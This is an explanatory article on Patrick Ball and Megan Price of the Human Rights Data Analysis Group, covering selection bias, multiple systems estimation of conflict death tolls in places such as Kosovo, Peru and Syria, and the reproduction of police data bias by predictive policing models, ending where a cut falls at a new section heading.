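# Patrick Ball and Megan Price on biased data and machine learning

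## Who Patrick Ball and Megan Price are and what they argue

Patrick Ball and Megan Price are statisticians who study mass violence. Ball is director of research and Price is executive director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to evidence of human rights violations. Much of their work is estimating how many people died in a war or under a repressive government when many of the deaths were never recorded. That work led them to a general warning about data. Since the mid-2010s they have applied it to machine learning, in which a program fits a rule to past examples and then uses the rule on new cases.

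The argument has three steps:

1. Data record what someone was able to observe.
2. What observers missed usually differs from what they saw.
3. A model trained on the data learns the pattern of observation, and its predictions repeat that pattern.

In *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, Price and Ball (2014) give the example of a conflict in which nearly all city killings are recorded but few rural ones are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose gunmen kill 100 people in a city and 100 in the surrounding villages, and a human rights office learns of 90 of the city killings and 20 of the village killings. City killings then make up 82 percent of the office's list. Anyone who treats the list as representative will conclude that the city is more dangerous, and a model trained on it will predict that most future killings will happen there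 too.

If the office had learned of 40 killings in each place, its list would have been badly incomplete, but the comparison between the city and the villages would still have been correct. Missing cases distort a comparison when the chance that a case reaches the list depends on the factor being studied.

Ball thinks this is normal. In a May 2015 talk, transcribed as Open Society Foundations' *Digital Echoes*, he said that he and his colleagues had collected 15 examples, and that raw data had been misleading in every country where they could check. He made a slightly weaker claim in September 2026, in *Using Statistics to Document Human Rights Violations*, an interview for Stattr@k, a website of the American Statistical Association. He said that over more than 35 years and in over 30 countries, he had found "almost always" a relationship between a victim's category and whether anyone can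 document the death.

That record is long, but it comes from one group and mostly from places where war or repression made documentation hard. HRDAG has also found small gaps. It estimated that 166 social movement leaders were killed in Colombia in 2016, and monitoring organisations had already documented 160 of those killings. In 2015 Ball said he thought the claim extended to almost all social statistics, but his worked examples all concerned killings.

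Ball made an exception for most of industry. He said Amazon's analysts, for example, can trust the patterns they find because they have every click of every customer. Price and Ball had drawn the same contrast a year earlier, but noted that business data can suffer from the same biases. That seems right, because Amazon's records may be complete for its customers but include nothing about people who never visited the site. Whether that gap matters depends on the question being asked.

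### The question from the truth commissions

Ball started in El Salvador in 1991, building databases for human rights groups. With the country's nongovernmental human rights commission, he linked the violence described in more than 9,000 testimonies to the careers of army officers. The project was meant to identify officers with enough allegations against them to justify forced retirement under the peace accords. According to Ball, the 100 officers the project ranked worst matched almost exactly the 100 whom an official commission then forced out.

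A partial list was good enough for that job. The testimonies against a particular colonel stand whether or not other victims ever came forward.

Ball spent the rest of the 1990s building databases for truth commissions, official bodies that investigate abuses after a conflict or a dictatorship. Near the end of the decade, people at the commissions in South Africa and Guatemala asked him how many killings there had been. By his account, he told the South Africans that the database held about 6,000, but they wanted to know how many people had died in political violence under apartheid. He had no idea, because the database could count only the killings recorded in it. In 2015 Ball described the previous 15 years as an attempt to answer the question properly, mainly through multiple systems estimation, which infers the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between separate lists.

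Courts have since heard his findings as evidence against Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian and Yugoslav president, and Efraín Ríos Montt, the former de facto president of Guatemala. Stanford HAI's *AI for Good Seminar Series* (2020) lists Price as lead statistician on an analysis of Guatemala's National Police Archive and on three reports, commissioned by the United Nations human rights office, about documented deaths in Syria. She has also worked directly on algorithms. Her biography in WiDS Worldwide's *What is the Cost of Being Wrong* (2023), the page for a Women in Data Science talk, mentions analyses of the "risk assessment" models used to make recommendations on pre-trial supervision in the United States.

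In 2014 their posts were reversed, with Ball as executive director and Price as director of research. HRDAG is small (Ball counted three full-time professionals in 2015), and its work mostly supports other people's arguments. Truth commissions, international criminal tribunals and human rights organisations have used its results. Ball says that at its best the group is a footnote in somebody else's report, though "a damn good footnote". Price describes the same role as a "technical appendix" in The Stanford Daily's *Researcher cautions against use of AI in criminal justice system* (2020).

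### Populations, samples and bias

The argument uses ordinary statistical vocabulary, which Price laid out for general readers in February 2026 in *Yes, Your Dataset is Probably Biased*, an essay for HRDAG's monthly newsletter.

A *population* is everyone or everything that a study is about. Price's example is the people of San Francisco, about whom researchers might want to know the average age or the share who own dogs. Researchers can rarely collect information on everyone, so they work with a *sample*, a subset of the population, such as a tenth of the city's residents. They then have to work out what the share of dog owners in the sample tells them about the share in the whole city.

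When a dataset covers the entire population, it is a *census*, and counting is enough. HRDAG has seldom had one. Price's example is Kosovo, where the group now believes its dataset accounts for every person killed in the conflict of the late 1990s. In 2015, Ball listed Kosovo, Bosnia, Northern Ireland and Israel-Palestine as having complete or nearly complete records, and he called such cases very rare.

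A *random sample* is the next best option. Researchers select members of the population by chance, with probabilities they can calculate. In a *simple* random sample, every member has the same probability of being selected. Price describes a representative sample as one that accurately reflects the population on every attribute that might be relevant to the question. A random sample is only approximately representative, but statisticians can calculate the likely error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

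Her example of a designed sample is the Guatemalan police archive, a warehouse with millions of decaying pages from about a century of police work, too many for anyone to read. Ball led a team that mapped the rooms and the stacks of paper in each, then designed a sample in several stages, selecting thousands of documents from different locations. It was not a simple random sample, but researchers can correct for unequal chances of selection as long as they know what those chances are.

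HRDAG's sample was later used in the trial of Héctor Bol de la Cruz, a Guatemalan police colonel, over the 1984 disappearance of Edgar Fernando García, a student and labour organiser. The defence attacked the police documents in the case because some lacked dates or stamps and others were torn or water-stained. HRDAG showed from its sample that documents all over the archive had the same pattern of flaws, and the court convicted Bol de la Cruz. However, the sample was drawn only from the documents in the warehouse, and even a perfect sample of those can only support conclusions about what the police wrote down and kept, which may differ from what they did.

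Most datasets are what statisticians call *convenience samples*, meaning that they are neither a census nor a random sample. Examples include testimonies to a truth commission, press reports, and videos of killings on YouTube. Price and Ball noted in 2014 that the name is misleading because such data are rarely convenient to collect.

Price defines *bias* as a systematic difference between the population and the sample that researchers observe. She specifies "systematic" because even a good random sample differs a little from its population by chance. *Selection bias* arises when the chance of entering the sample varies across the population and is related to the attribute under study, as in the invented list of city and village killings. Bias in this sense does not imply that whoever collected the data was prejudiced. Ball even prefers databases from politically partisan groups because,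 he argues, they know their own communities well and bring in cases that others miss.

A larger convenience sample is not necessarily better. Suppose the office in the earlier example had begun with 45 of the city killings and 20 of the village killings, a list that is 69 percent urban. Mobile phones then double the number of city killings it records but add none from the villages. The list grows from 65 names to 110, and the urban share rises to 82 percent, further from the true share of 50 percent. Ball describes this effect when he says that big data amplifies selection bias. It does not always happen, because new records could also come from the villages, but Ball claims that in practice they come mostly from places that were already visible.

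Price concludes that any dataset other than a census or a carefully designed random sample is "likely to be biased", and adds that statisticians have tools to correct the bias. Ball had argued in 2015 that anyone who wants rigorous statistics without a census or a random sample must use a statistical model of how the cases came to be in the data.

A machine learning model learns its rule from records called *training data*. Researchers hold back other records, called *test data*, to compare the model's predictions with known answers. Both usually come from the same collection, so a model can do very well on the test data and still reproduce every gap in that collection.

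### From conflict deaths to algorithms

Ball was making the first two steps of the argument well before he spoke publicly about algorithms. HURIDOCS's *A Conversation with Patrick Ball, vice president of the Benetech HRDAG* (2011) describes a talk, with examples from six countries, on how statistics from direct observation can misrepresent the pattern of violence. HRDAG was then part of Benetech, a technology nonprofit. The 2014 paper applied the point to "big data". Price and Ball wrote that big data tools had succeeded in business because companies hold all or nearly all of the relevant data, and that data about social life are seldom so complete. A revised version followed in a journal for official statisticians. HRDAG's *Update of Iraq and Syria Data in New Paper* (2015) explains that the paper was published twice to reach both those statisticians and foreign policy readers.

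The "Digital Echoes" talk of 28 May 2015 was also mostly about killings, in Iraq and Syria and by police in the United States. HRDAG's announcement, *Digital Echoes* (2015), states the thesis that patterns in data "tend to reflect how the data was collected". Machine learning came up only when a data science student in the audience asked about it. Ball answered that HRDAG used it a great deal, chiefly to find records of the same death in different lists, and that its use in policing worried him. He was already making the third step of the argument, that such models learn from crimes known to the police and so predict policing, not crime.

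Machine learning soon became a main subject of their work. Price gave a keynote in London, published as *Machine learning for human rights advocacy* (Price 2016), on what these methods could do for human rights work and on their serious consequences. The same year, HRDAG's Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the group's study of predictive policing, the use of past crime records to forecast where crime will occur and where to send police. Ball and Price have both used the study's Oakland example in talks, but Lum and Isaac wrote the article, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* makes clear.

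On 23 October 2018 Ball gave a keynote at the Open Source Summit, a software conference in Edinburgh, again under the title "Digital Echoes". The examples had changed, and Shein (2018) reports three of them in *Machine Learning, Biased Models, and Finding the Truth*: deaths in the prisons of Chad's former president Hissène Habré, a model that predicts where searchers will find hidden graves in Mexico, and predictive policing in Oakland. The Mexico example supported the use of machine learning, and the Oakland example criticised it. Ball also stated the third step in general form, saying that if the data do not represent the population to which people intend to apply the model, the model will probably reproduce any bias in the data. In 2019, when he and Price surveyed the statistics of lethal violence for other specialists, they covered bias in training data as a separate topic alongside the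 older problem of counting the dead.

Ball's criticism of predictive policing had been largely about what the models learn. At Stanford on 24 February 2020, Price discussed what better data would require. To have unbiased arrest data, she said, the police would need to know about every crime in an area. "That sounds like more surveillance; that might not be better," The Stanford Daily quotes her as saying. She also asked who bears the consequences when a model errs. Ball had raised that question in Edinburgh, and in *The ghost in the machine* (Grossman, 2017) he had asked what kind of error people want a machine to make. Price made it the subject of a talk, "What is the Cost of Being Wrong?", at Women in Data Science in March 2023, a few weeks after Ball gave "Digital Echoes" in Oxford.

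In 2026 both went back to the first two steps. Price's February essay is about populations and samples, and mentions AI only as a source of convincing fakes. Ball's September interview is about victims whom nobody documents. He says counting the cases he can see would only describe "observability", and adding more sources does not solve the problem because many of them miss the same victims.

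## Why recorded data differ from what happened

The *coverage rate* of a dataset is the share of real events that it records. An office that documents 80 of 100 killings has a coverage rate of 80 percent. The office cannot calculate this rate from its own files alone, because it would also need to know the true number of killings.

Suppose gunmen kill 100 people in March and the office documents 80 of the deaths. In April they kill 300, but the fighting has scattered the office's contacts, so it documents only 20 percent of the deaths, or 60. Recorded killings fall by a quarter even though actual killings tripled.

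Anyone who reads a trend from raw counts is assuming that coverage was the same at every point on the graph. Ball made this point in a 2015 talk, transcribed by Open Society Foundations, in answer to people who stick to raw counts to avoid making assumptions. The assumption can be somewhat wrong without much harm. With 70 percent coverage in April, the office would have had 210 records, and its graph would have understated the rise but still shown an increase. Serious errors occur when coverage changes about as much as the violence does.

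Ball says he watched this happen in Congo in 2010, in United Nations meetings about protecting civilians. The participants spoke the local languages and knew the militias, and they discussed the risks well until someone put a graph on the table. One graph showed a decline in violence by the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group. Ball objected that the staff who documented its attacks had gone on leave. His colleagues replied that they had already reported the decline to the Security Council. He said the discussion had gone from a PhD seminar to *Sesame Street*. In his 2026 interview with Stattr@k, he used "Sesame Street statistics" to describe the idea that all the deaths are on the screen and an analyst can freeze the picture and count them.

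### Small killings in Iraq and a hidden peak in Syria

Coverage can also differ between kinds of event. Iraq Body Count, which British researchers started in 2003, uses media reports to record violent deaths in Iraq. According to Ball, its researchers thought the press covered Iraq closely enough for their data to support comparisons, such as between male and female victims or between perpetrators.

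Price and Ball grouped the incidents by number of victims (one, two to five, six to 14, and 15 or more) and looked at how many sources had reported each. Nearly all the single-victim incidents had only one or two sources. Every incident with 15 or more victims had more than one, and most had many. Ball was interested in the incidents with no source, which the database cannot contain. If many single killings reached exactly one source, many others probably reached none, whereas few large bombings can have escaped the press entirely. He estimated the chance of a press report at close to 1 for a large incident and perhaps as low as 0.2 for a small one.

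The missing killings also differed in kind from the recorded ones. According to Ball, most small incidents were shootings of selected men by Shia militias, mainly around Baghdad. Large incidents were mostly bombings, air strikes and massacres by al-Qaeda in Iraq, other insurgents or coalition forces, and they killed women and children as well as men. A database weighted towards large incidents therefore understated the militias' part in the war.

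The step from "one source" to "no source" is an extrapolation. It gives a direction but not the number of missing killings. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) offers some support from other conflicts. It uses experts' judgements to simulate plausible death tolls for events in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records. In its simulations for 2020 to 2022, relative under-reporting was higher in Syria, where most events were small, than in Ethiopia, which had fewer but far deadlier events, even though the program's coders considered the information from Syria better. This support is limited because the experts were estimating how many deaths the records had missed, and nobody had found those deaths.

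HRDAG used its Syrian data to estimate what share of killings had been documented in each area and month. It merged more than 300,000 records from Syrian documentation groups into about 191,000 identified deaths between March 2011 and April 2014, then divided the documented deaths for each area and month by its estimate of total killings. Between July 2012 and June 2013, the documented share was 80 to 85 percent in some places and 10 to 15 percent in others. It rose and fell from month to month with no pattern that Ball could see, and in some areas HRDAG had too little information to make an estimate.

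In Hama, documented deaths declined steadily from December 2012 to March 2013, while HRDAG's estimates show a huge peak in January. The group then found in newspaper reports that government forces had taken Hama in January and held it until February. Ball concluded that documentation groups could not work properly under government control. The newspapers are useful evidence from outside the model, but the peak itself is an estimate that HRDAG inferred from how rarely different lists named the same victims that month.

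### Estimating the deaths that no list contains

That inference is multiple systems estimation. In its simplest form, two groups have each compiled a list of victims. Let N be the unknown number of deaths, A the number on one list, B the number on the other, and M the number on both. A death has a chance of A/N of being on the first list and B/N of being on the second. If the lists are independent, the chance of being on both is the product of the two:

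M/N = (A/N) × (B/N)

Multiplying both sides by N² gives MN = AB, and so N = AB/M.

With A = 200, B = 150 and M = 60, the lists name 290 different people and the formula gives N = 500, so 210 deaths are on neither list.

Ball explains the logic with two dark rooms and a handful of balls that click when they collide. If someone throws the balls into each room and hears more clicks in one, they can infer that it is smaller. But if the balls are slightly magnetic, they click too often and the room seems smaller than it is. *List dependence* similarly makes the estimated death toll too low. Suppose both groups get their names from the same newspapers, so 100 names appear on both lists instead of 60. The estimate falls to 300 even though 500 people died, and the lists look nearly complete because they miss the same deaths.

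*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out four assumptions behind the formula: nobody enters or leaves the population, everyone has the same chance of capture, the lists are independent, and analysts match records without error. If some people are more likely to be captured than others, the lists become dependent even when the two groups compiling them never communicate. For example, suppose 250 people die in a town and 250 in villages, and each group independently finds 80 percent of the town deaths and 20 percent of the village deaths. Each list has 250 names, 170 of them shared, and the formula gives about 368 deaths instead of 500. The formula gives the correct 250 for each area when analysts apply it to the town and the villages separately.

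Splitting the data like this, which statisticians call *stratification*, works only when the records include the traits that made some deaths easier to find.

The formula can also give too high an estimate. If analysts miss that two records describe the same person, M is too low and N too high. Some lists, such as emigration registers, also remove people from later lists, and *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) warns that ignoring this makes the estimate too large.

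### Police killings in the United States

In March 2015 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics used the two-list method to estimate that police had killed about 7,400 people over eight years (2003 to 2009, and 2011). One list was the bureau's own database of arrest-related deaths, compiled mostly from media reports, and the other was the FBI's homicide database.

Lum and Ball thought this estimate was too low, since a victim prominent enough to appear in the newspapers was also more likely to be in the FBI's files. The Bureau of Justice Statistics acknowledged this dependence but did not know how to correct for it. The dependence between two lists can't be estimated from those lists alone, so Lum and Ball used a range of values from Kosovo, Colombia, Guatemala, Syria and Sierra Leone, where HRDAG had more lists. They considered the Colombian lists especially similar to the American ones. Their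 corrected estimate was about 10,000 deaths. According to Pacific Standard's *Justice by the Numbers*, the official estimate implied that about 30 percent of the deaths were missing from the national data, and the correction raised that to half.

The direction of the correction is convincing, but its size depends on whether official lists record American police killings in roughly the way that human rights groups record killings in Colombia. The American data are not enough to determine this.

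Ball compared the ten thousand deaths over eight years, or 1,250 a year, with all US homicides. The transcript gives the homicide total as "about 1,600" a year, but the figure must be about 16,000, because he put the police share at 7.8 percent. He thought the real share was closer to 10 percent, since the data covered only about 70 percent of jurisdictions. Strangers commit about a quarter of homicides, so he concluded that police were responsible for more than a third of homicides by strangers. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Reconsiders Deaths During Arrest* puts that share at approximately one-third.

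Without the allowance for missing jurisdictions, 1,250 deaths a year is 31 percent of killings by strangers, or 23 percent if the official estimate is used instead. The comparison also treats everyone killed by police as the victim of a stranger. When an audience member asked how many had known the officer, Ball said he didn't know, though the accounts he had read suggested very few.

### What the correction assumes

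With three or more lists, analysts can model the dependence between pairs of lists instead of taking it from another country. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a Q&A on the method, presents this as the alternative to assuming independence. If lists A and B overlap unusually often among the people on list C, A and B probably tend to include the same sort of victim.

However, one assumption always remains. Three lists, A, B and C, divide the dead into eight groups according to which lists they are on, and analysts can count only seven, because the eighth is on no list. Analysts usually estimate its size by assuming "no highest-order interaction", which for three lists means that the association between A and B is equally strong among people on C and people not on C. The estimate is then the product of the three counts of people on exactly one list and the count of people on all three,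 divided by the product of the three counts of people on exactly two. Analysts cannot check the assumption against the data, because the people not on C include the uncounted group.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that this is the main weakness of the method. Two models can fit the recorded deaths equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. Their example is a dataset that Ball and colleagues used in 2002, with four lists naming 4,400 people killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues estimated the total once with the usual assumption, and once by assuming only that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent. They preferred the second assumption because the two organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places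 and had not tried to include or exclude each other's witnesses.

Kosovo is also one of the few places where a near-complete count exists. The Kosovo Memory Book register documents 13,517 war victims from 1998 to 2000. In *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, Krüger and Ball (2014) compared the register with ten other databases and concluded that it was unlikely to be missing more than a few tens of deaths. In *A Triumph of Remembering*, an outside evaluation commissioned by the register's publisher, Spagat (2014) compared the 2002 estimate with the register's count of violent deaths for the same months.

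| Source for Kosovo, spring 1999 | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo Memory Book, near-complete count | 9,790 | none |
| Ball and colleagues, 2002 estimate | 10,356 | 9,002 to 12,122 |
| Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, two lists independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| The same, with fairly strong dependence | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |
| The same authors, no highest-order interaction | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |

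The 2002 estimate was within 6 percent of the count, an impressive result so soon after the war. But Ball's team had also assumed no highest-order interaction, so the rest of the model evidently matters a lot too. Spagat adds that false reports inflate such estimates by more than the number of false reports, and the register's staff ruled out thousands of reported victims, some of whom they found alive.

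The regional figures were less accurate. The 2002 estimates made the north the deadliest region, with 3,925 deaths there and 3,188 in the west. The register has 3,138 in the north and 3,662 in the west. Spagat considers the regional figures fairly consistent, given the random error in smaller categories, but the estimates reversed the order of the top two regions, and Ball says comparisons matter more than totals.

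Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that when analysts cannot justify an assumption from what they know about the lists, they should not publish an estimate. Others publish estimates and state the limitation. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) gives a range of 6,210 to 15,701 unrecorded deaths and states that any method of this kind relies on "fundamentally untestable assumptions". Dulce Rubio and colleagues estimate 59,441 deaths in Gaza from 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. They too assume no highest-order interaction, and the interval does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

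### The dispute over Peru

The longest argument about HRDAG's use of the method concerns Peru, where the state fought the Maoist Shining Path guerrillas between 1980 and 2000. In 2003, Ball and colleagues estimated for the country's truth commission that about 69,280 people had died and that the Shining Path had killed more of them than the state. These findings shocked many Peruvians.

The lists differed widely on who was responsible. One human rights organisation, COMISEDH, had recorded 2,933 killings by the state and 78 by the Shining Path. The commission's list had 6,056 by the state and 9,034 by the Shining Path. So few Shining Path killings appeared on any list other than the commission's that in most areas the analysts had no overlap to work with. They therefore estimated the killings by both sides together and subtracted their estimate for the state. Their estimates were 31,331 killings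 by the Shining Path and 20,458 by the state.

In 2019 Silvio Rendon published a reanalysis that rejected the subtraction. He estimated Shining Path killings directly in the nine areas, out of 59, that had enough data, and extrapolated to the other 50. His total was 18,341, lower than the commission's figure for killings by the state.

Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied that the nine areas were unrepresentative and that later evidence had already superseded the result. A government survey published in 2006 had recorded many more Shining Path killings. In HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), the combined lists contain 19,636 such killings, after the analysts statistically assigned a perpetrator to records that lacked one. An estimate that includes unrecorded deaths should not be lower than the number of recorded ones.

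Rendon replied in *A truth commission did not tell the truth* that the new data were provisional. He put the documented count at 17,687 without the assigned records, and said this was much closer to his estimate than to the commission's. He also found that the models behind the subtraction often predicted negative numbers of killings, and that only one of 58 areas met the commission's own standards. He called for a retraction.

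His point about closeness to the documented count is weak, because that count is a minimum and the true total could be far higher. Even the upper end of his 95 percent interval, 21,045, allows for only about 1,400 undocumented killings. His criticism of the subtraction is much stronger. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont dropped the subtraction when they redid the analysis with seven lists in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019), and they acknowledged that many of the 2003 solutions had relied on untestable assumptions.

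Their new model sorts victims into hidden classes with different chances of being on each list. It gave two answers, depending on what the analysts assumed in advance about those chances:

| | Cautious setting (recommended) | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 58,234 (56,741 to 61,289) | 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387) |
| By the Shining Path | 33,736 | 34,267 |
| By the state | 22,331 | 29,391 |
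| Probability that the Shining Path killed more | almost 100% | 89.7% |

The two intervals for the total do not overlap, so the choice of setting matters more than either interval suggests. A deeper problem is that the Peruvian model is not limited to three classes. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues proved that models with hidden classes can determine the number of people missing from all the lists only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. The finding that the Shining Path killed more people than the state looks fairly secure, but the total could easily be wrong by 10,000.

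### Whether more data make the bias worse

Ball's claim that big data amplifies selection bias combines two effects. A larger random sample has less chance error. For example, a poll of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a poll of 10,000 has a margin of about one. But collecting more records in the same way does not reduce selection bias. In the earlier example of the city and the villages, the list that was 82 percent urban would still be 32 points off with a million records. The calculated margin of error would be tiny, so the office would be much more confident in the wrong number.

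"Amplifies" is a stronger claim, because it means that the bias itself grows, as it did in that example when mobile phones added only city killings. In Ball's own example, when a lawyer is killed in a city centre at noon, the world hears about it before dinner, and now hears about it thousands of times, but it still doesn't hear about peasants killed three days' walk from a road. He said that most of eastern Congo has good mobile coverage, but villagers who have never had anything good come from outside have little reason to report a massacre to outsiders.

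That claim is plausible, but Ball admitted in the talk that he was "asserting" it. His cases from Iraq, Syria and the United States show uneven coverage, but none compares a small collection with a larger one from the same conflict. In Peru, where that comparison is possible, the bias shrank as data were added. The Shining Path was responsible for 43 percent of the victims in the lists merged in 2003 and 51 percent once the government survey was added. The 2019 estimates put its true share at 52 or 58 percent. The survey had reached victims whom earlier human rights work had largely ignored. More data can reduce the bias when someone looks for the missing cases, but most big datasets are not collected that way.

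Ball's exception for companies such as Amazon fits this, because a complete record of customers' clicks has a coverage rate of 100 percent and therefore no selection bias to amplify.

Ball considers crowd-mapping the worst case. Ushahidi, a platform that collects text messages from the public, displayed reports as dots of different sizes on a map. A large dot might mean more violence, or just that more people nearby had heard of Ushahidi. Ball is happy to use such reports as one more list in an estimate, or to learn that a particular killing took place. But he said that all of these sources "will fail egregiously" when used to find the hot spot of homicides so that someone can send resources there.

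## How a model trained on police records repeats their gaps

Police records have the same weakness as lists of war deaths. The number of offences on file for a district is the true number multiplied by the coverage rate:

recorded crime = true crime × coverage rate

A model trained on police records forecasts recorded crime, which is the number of offences multiplied by the share that the police record. Suppose districts A and B each have 100 offences a year, and the police record 60 in A and 30 in B. The model will forecast twice as much crime in A. Nothing in the records shows that this is wrong, because 60 records could come from 100 offences at 60 percent coverage or from 60 offences at full coverage. Neither a better algorithm nor more years of the same records can separate the number of offences from the coverage. If B really had 150 offences, still at 30 percent coverage, it would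 have only 45 records to A's 60, and police who followed the forecast would go to the safer district.

Test data from the same records won't reveal the error, because they also split two to one. To find it, someone has to measure crime without relying on the police, for example by surveying victims.

At this stage the model only repeats the bias, since the ratio is 2:1 in both the records and the forecast. The bias grows only if the forecasts change the records the model is later trained on, which is called a *feedback loop*. Suppose the forecast leads the police to move patrols from B to A, and the next year they record 70 offences in A and 20 in B. Offending hasn't changed, but the recorded ratio is now 3.5:1, and a model retrained on the new records will forecast that ratio.

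Even then, whether the ratio grows depends on how the police use the forecast. Suppose they have extra officers who will find 30 more offences wherever they go. If they divide those officers two to one, in line with the forecast, the records become 80 and 40 and the ratio stays at 2:1. If they send all of them to A, the records become 90 and 30, a ratio of 3:1.

### The Oakland study

In *To predict and serve* (2016), Lum and Isaac looked for both effects in drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because public health surveys measure drug use independently of the police.

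They started with a *synthetic population*, a set of simulated residents whose demographics match those of the real city. They combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid laid over Oakland. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city. In the police records, however, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

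Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software, had published in a journal. It comes from models of earthquakes, in which one shock raises the chance of another nearby. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, give the formula for the expected crime rate λ in one grid square at time t:

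λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's baseline rate, and the sum covers every earlier recorded crime in the square, each at time tᵢ. Unrecorded crimes add nothing to the sum, so they don't raise the expected rate. Each recorded crime raises it by θω at first, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω.

For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac used the earlier police records to forecast the drug crime rate in each square, and identified the squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra policing. It mostly flagged areas that the police records already over-represented. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software was "predicting future policing, not future crime". Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across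 the groups.

Those results assume that extra patrols don't change how many crimes the police find. In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the additions into later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than in a run without the additions.

The study was a simulation. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions from a working PredPol system, and according to Pacific Standard, Oakland officials had only briefly considered buying the software. The study shows what the algorithm would have recommended from Oakland's records, but not how officers would have acted on those recommendations.

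### Ball's claim that machine learning amplifies disparities

In his 2018 Edinburgh keynote, Ball showed a map of estimated drug use in Oakland, with the highest density near the University of California, and then an animation of the model running on arrest data. The predictions appeared exactly where the arrests had been. Shein reports that Ball said he meant "bias" in the technical sense, and that he also described the error as under-predicting "white crime". He then said that machine learning "does not simply recycle racial disparities in policing" but amplifies them.

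Lum and Isaac were more careful. They wrote that models trained on biased data reproduce the biases and "in some cases amplify" them. In her summary for HRDAG, Lum wrote that the software "may amplify" them. The qualification matters because the racial disparities they reported come from the first experiment, which has no feedback. Amplification appears only in the second, and it depends on the 20 percent increase they put in. In the example of the two districts, adding 20 percent to A's 60 records gives 72, and the ratio rises from 2:1 to 2.4:1 whatever the true pattern of crime. Officers plausibly find more drug crime where they spend more time, but Lum and Isaac assumed the size of this effect and did not measure it.

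They also compared the forecasts with estimated drug use rather than with Oakland's existing patrols, so their results can't show that PredPol would have made policing more unequal than it was. Ball went beyond the study by stating as a finding something that could well happen but that the study didn't show.

HRDAG has overstated the result in another way. On its *USA* page, it says it demonstrated how racial bias is "baked into the algorithms". But in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum wrote that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the same data, and that the study was not an indictment of PredPol in particular.

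Price's version is easier to defend. At Stanford in 2020, she said that police data direct departments back to the same neighbourhoods without necessarily revealing much about actual crime. The Stanford Daily's report of the talk, which does not mention Oakland, quotes her as arguing that predictive policing is no improvement over the status quo. She would be right even if forecasts merely repeated existing patrols.

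But the status quo often involves forecasting too. In *hot spots policing*, departments use simple statistics to find the places with the most recorded crime and send officers there. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated both approaches in Baltimore for 300 days. Hot spots policing had a similar feedback problem. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become the more biased of the two in a longer simulation. This is also only a simulation, but it includes the comparison missing from the Oakland study, and the result is less favourable to Price than her argument would suggest.

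### Objections to the drug data

Drug users may lie in surveys, and a national survey may not describe Oakland well. Lum and Isaac replied that people have much stronger reasons to hide drug use from the police than from health researchers, who cannot arrest them. A harder problem is that the estimates place drug crime where users live, although people also buy, sell and use drugs elsewhere. Lum answered that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties.

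That leaves about a third of the incidents, including dealing, which she acknowledged is less likely to happen near the offender's home. Even if these offences made true drug crime ten times as common in the two heavily policed areas as elsewhere, a 200-fold gap in arrests would still leave a factor of 20 to be explained by population density and policing. So the direction of the bias seems fairly secure, though the survey can't establish its size. The feedback experiment doesn't use the survey.

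PredPol raised a different objection, that it didn't forecast drug crimes. The company told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. This was a sensible reason to leave drug crimes out, and it is also Lum and Isaac's argument. PredPol also said that its software uses no data on race, which "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations found with other systems. That doesn't follow, because the model of districts A and B had no data on race either, and its forecast was still wrong by a factor of two. If the residents of A and B differ by race, the error will also differ by race.

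A feedback loop should be weaker for crimes such as burglary and car theft, because the police mostly learn about them from victims and patrols have less influence over the records. But the share of crimes recorded still varies, because some communities call the police less often than others. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who generated artificial crimes and then deleted some from each district, removing a larger share where victims report crime less often. Two forecasting models trained on the remaining crimes both predicted too few hotspots in the districts where victims seldom reported.

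In that case the likely harm is too little police protection. The racial pattern can also vary by city. When Semsar and colleagues trained their models on all of Baltimore's recorded crime from 2018 and 2019, the feedback loop in some cases sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. The mechanism therefore applies to crimes that victims report, but the racial pattern in Oakland may not.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

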